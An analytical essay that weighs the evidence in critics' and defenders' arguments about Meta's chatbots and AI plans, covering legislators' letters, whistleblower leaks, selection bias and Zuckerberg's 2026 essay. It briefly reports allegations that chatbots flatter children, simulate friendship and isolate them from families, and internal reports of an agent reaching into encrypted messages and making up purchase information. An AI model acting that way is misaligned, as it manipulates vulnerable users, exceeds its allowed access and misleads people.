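Hawley told Meta that over 70% of American children are now using AI chatbots. Ten days earlier, Markey (2025) had cited a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. If Hawley's number came from the same survey, he described teenagers as children and counted anyone who had ever tried a chatbot as a current user. He also told Zuckerberg that "your company's products are responsible" and then described the testimony of three parents, without saying that any of their children had used Meta's chatbots. At least one error favored Meta. In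 a June 2026 interview with El País, Frances Haugen gave New Mexico's jury penalty as $325 million, when it was $375 million.

The attorneys general were less careful about social media than about chatbots. They described the lawsuits against Google and Character.ai as allegations, but said that social media had "caused significant harm to children". They wrote this seven months before juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta, when many of the letter's signatories were suing the company. Campaigners also sometimes read too much into settlements, since a company can accept a rule without conceding that anyone had the right to impose it. Bansal and Hendrix quote one campaigner who said that by asking a court to approve its new protections for teenagers, Meta "admits" that law enforcers can regulate its design.

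Haugen compares Meta with other companies more fairly than most of its critics do. Pascual (2026), in *‘We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents’*, asked her how Meta had changed since 2021. She said it promised to double its efforts on safety and did so for about two years, hiring many people and building many systems. In her account, Elon Musk then dismissed X's safety staff without suffering for it, and one company after another copied him. If she is right, weak incentives across the industry explain the decline in safety work better than Zuckerberg's character does.

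Hawley describes the mechanism in the most detail, saying that chatbots keep children engaged by simulating friendship, agreeing with their darkest thoughts and isolating them from their families. Researchers can test each of these claims, and Meta already measures sycophancy in its models. Béjar's testimony suggests another test. Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*, reports that Béjar said employees' pay was linked to keeping users online. Meta could disclose whether the people building Muse have similar targets.

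Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that Meta's agents should share each user's goals and values, not the company's. Austin's best point is to ask what happens when a user values harassment, but Austin leaves out that Zuckerberg went on to allow for "important legal and safety boundaries". Those boundaries matter a lot, and the essay doesn't describe them.

None of these mechanisms has much to do with catastrophic risk. The most relevant criticism there hardly depends on Meta's past. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, by Casey Newton, does recall that Zuckerberg's last project on this scale produced Facebook and Instagram. But Newton's main objection is that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would cope with a harm that nobody can fix afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. That would be a serious gap even if Meta had a spotless history. (Newton discloses that his fiancé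 works at Anthropic, one of Meta's competitors.)

### Whether anything could change a critic's mind

Markey wants Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots until it can "adequately demonstrate" that they are safe for children. He doesn't define "adequately", but Meta could at least try to meet the condition. The attorneys general set a clearer condition, that chatbots must not have sexualised conversations with children. Austin credits Zuckerberg with having once paid for teams like his, so rebuilding them would presumably earn Meta some credit.

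Yank-Jacobs reads Zuckerberg's essay as either a cynical cover for his business interests or a sincere expression of confused values. Neither reading allows that he might have a point. Similarly, After Babel argued that nobody should be surprised by Meta's chatbot rules after the disclosures by Haugen, Béjar and Sarah Wynn-Williams, another former employee. That argument is reasonable only if better rules would have surprised its writers and made them think a little better of Meta.

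Haugen made an early prediction of this kind in November 2021, when she warned about privacy in Meta's plans for virtual reality, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook whistleblower says metaverse adds more privacy concerns* reports. Savage later testified that Meta had shut down investigations showing that its virtual reality products exposed children to sexual material. Meta disputes the researchers' account. If Savage is right, Haugen was right to expect trouble, although the worst of it concerned children's safety more than privacy. But anyone who predicts that a very large company's new product will have some serious problem is likely to be right.

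### Companies that study harm leave more evidence

Much of the evidence against Meta exists because Meta paid researchers to look for problems. Suppose two companies each have 100 features that hurt some of their users. One company studies 80 of them and the other studies 10, and one study in ten becomes public. The public would then learn about eight harmful features at the first company and one at the second.

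80 studies × 1/10 = 8 damaging documents

10 studies × 1/10 = 1 damaging document

The companies are equally harmful, but the one that investigated its harms more thoroughly looks eight times worse. If the public judges companies this way, their lawyers will advise them not to investigate.

In 2023 Markey asked Meta whether it had studied how chatbots affect young users socially and emotionally, and he says that the company ignored the question. He concluded in his letter that Meta was either hiding its research or not doing any, and that either would be a failure. Meta could have avoided both criticisms by doing the research and telling him about it, so he was not faulting the company no matter what it did. His mistake was to overlook the possibility that studies had begun but had no results yet, although he acknowledged that researchers had had little time.

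Critics can answer most of the objection by separating what Meta found from what it did next. Whoever commissioned the survey showing that strangers proposition young teenagers deserves credit, but critics can still fault Meta for leaving teenagers' accounts public for years afterwards. A company that studied a problem and promptly fixed it would have documents recording the fix, which it could show to a jury.

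Meta also doesn't deserve full credit for studying its own harms, because it ended its best-designed experiment on quitting Facebook after a pilot produced unwelcome results. But companies that never look for harm have also made a choice. Hawley asked Meta for every study of how its chatbots affect children, including any it had suppressed, delayed or discontinued. If legislators demanded the same of every chatbot developer, companies would gain less by not studying harm.

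The objection succeeds against critics who treat any alarming internal message as proof of recklessness. In November 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta posts about faults in Muse, such as getting into encrypted personal messages and making up information about purchases. The posts are evidence about Muse's quality, but employees at a careful company would report such faults too. Judging Meta's management would require knowing how quickly it fixed them.

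### Leaked documents are a selected sample

Haugen was looking for evidence of harm, and the roughly 21,000 documents she took were a small fraction of what the company produces. Even a well-run company would look bad if its opponents chose which of its documents to publish.

Selective evidence is a bigger problem for a claim about how often something happens than for a claim about a single decision, such as Zuckerberg's veto of the filter ban. Fortune (2021) quotes Haugen saying that Facebook had shown "over and over again" that it chose profit over safety, and Blackburn and Blumenthal used the word "consistently". Suppose critics have found 20 safety proposals that Meta's leaders rejected. These known rejections would be 80% of all proposals if staff made 25, but only 4% if staff made 500, and nobody outside Meta knows which total is closer to the truth.

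The critics' best reply is that Meta has the rest of the documents. If the full files showed that its leaders usually approved safety proposals, Meta could publish a count or let an outsider examine a random sample. Its failure to do so is only weak evidence against it, since an innocent company might also worry about privacy, trade secrets and giving its opponents more to quote.

Trials correct for the selective use of documents better than leaks do, because the defendant can respond with its own documents. Meta had that chance in New Mexico and lost before both a jury and a judge. Those losses are a good answer to the claim that the case against Meta consists only of quotations taken out of context. They don't establish that Meta's leaders usually put growth first, which neither the jury nor the judge had to decide.

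The critics' case is also stronger because their evidence comes from several people. Haugen, Béjar and Savage worked on different products, so one person's grudge can't explain all of it. Haugen told El País that for every famous whistleblower, a hundred people quietly pass documents to the right person. But employees who think their company handles safety well rarely leak anything, so even a hundred leakers could share the same bias.

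Fortune (2021) reported that Haugen's material also went to the SEC and the attorneys general of five states. These officials could read documents the newspapers had left out, but only from the set Haugen had selected. In October 2026, she argued in Here & Now's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* that helping whistleblowers is the best hope of reining in AI. Whistleblowers are good at revealing that a problem exists, but a random sample of 100 safety proposals would be more useful for finding out how common it is than another 10,000 leaked pages.

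### Meta's defenders

Meta's spokespeople often answer one criticism at a time. After a press report described disturbing tests of its chatbots, the company called the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", according to Storyboard18, but said it had taken extra measures anyway. A few extreme tests can show what a chatbot is capable of, but not how often real children encounter it. Meta has the usage data that could show this.

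The fullest defence of Meta's plans is Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, which doesn't mention the accusations. PPC Land found no mention of "Facebook", "Instagram" or "advertising" in the essay's roughly 6,500 words. Illingworth (2026) points out in *Meta Says The Future of AI Is For Everyone (It Isn't)* that the essay cites no sources.

Zuckerberg himself uses Meta's record as evidence when it is favourable. He writes that Meta has focused on "putting power in people's hands" since its founding, and cites WhatsApp's encryption as a model for the privacy of its future agents. WhatsApp is a fair example, but Meta can't offer part of its history as a reason to trust it and dismiss the rest as irrelevant.

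He also finds the history of biological weapons reassuring. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, he writes, and this has rarely become a significant issue. His inference from an old risk to a new one has the same weakness as the critics' inference from Instagram to AI, because circumstances have changed: few of the people who might have wanted such a weapon in those decades had the expert help that AI could offer.

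His comparison with other companies is selective. He says most other labs build AI for companies, governments and other institutions, but Forlini reports that OpenAI released a rival to Muse within weeks. He has better support for his claim that the heads of all the leading labs have extensive control over releases.

Zuckerberg says Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples of biological misuse begin to appear. Waiting for harm to appear would be sensible with a feed that keeps teenagers awake, but with a pandemic, the response could come far too late. He told Axios that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks other people raise. Not everyone at Meta shares his priorities. According to Platformer, Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, signed a July 2026 statement asking the US government for a framework to slow AI development.

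The record is most useful against one step in the essay. Zuckerberg argues that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, Meta will have solved the problem of aligning them with their users' interests. Billions of people also adopted Facebook, including during the years when its default settings let strangers' apps collect their data. This rebuttal requires only that a product can be popular while working against its users in ways they can't see. It doesn't depend on anyone's character or on which documents leaked.

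An argument can be right whoever makes it, which is a good reply to Meta's critics that its defenders rarely use. Mike Masnick accepts much of Zuckerberg's case for decentralised AI without trusting him. Meta's record in Myanmar has no bearing on whether widely available models make the world safer, which is a question about attackers and defenders. But Zuckerberg's essay also contains promises, including a private mode in which even Meta can't see a user's information. Until outsiders can check a promise like that, it is reasonable for people deciding whether to believe it to consider how Meta has kept its earlier ones.
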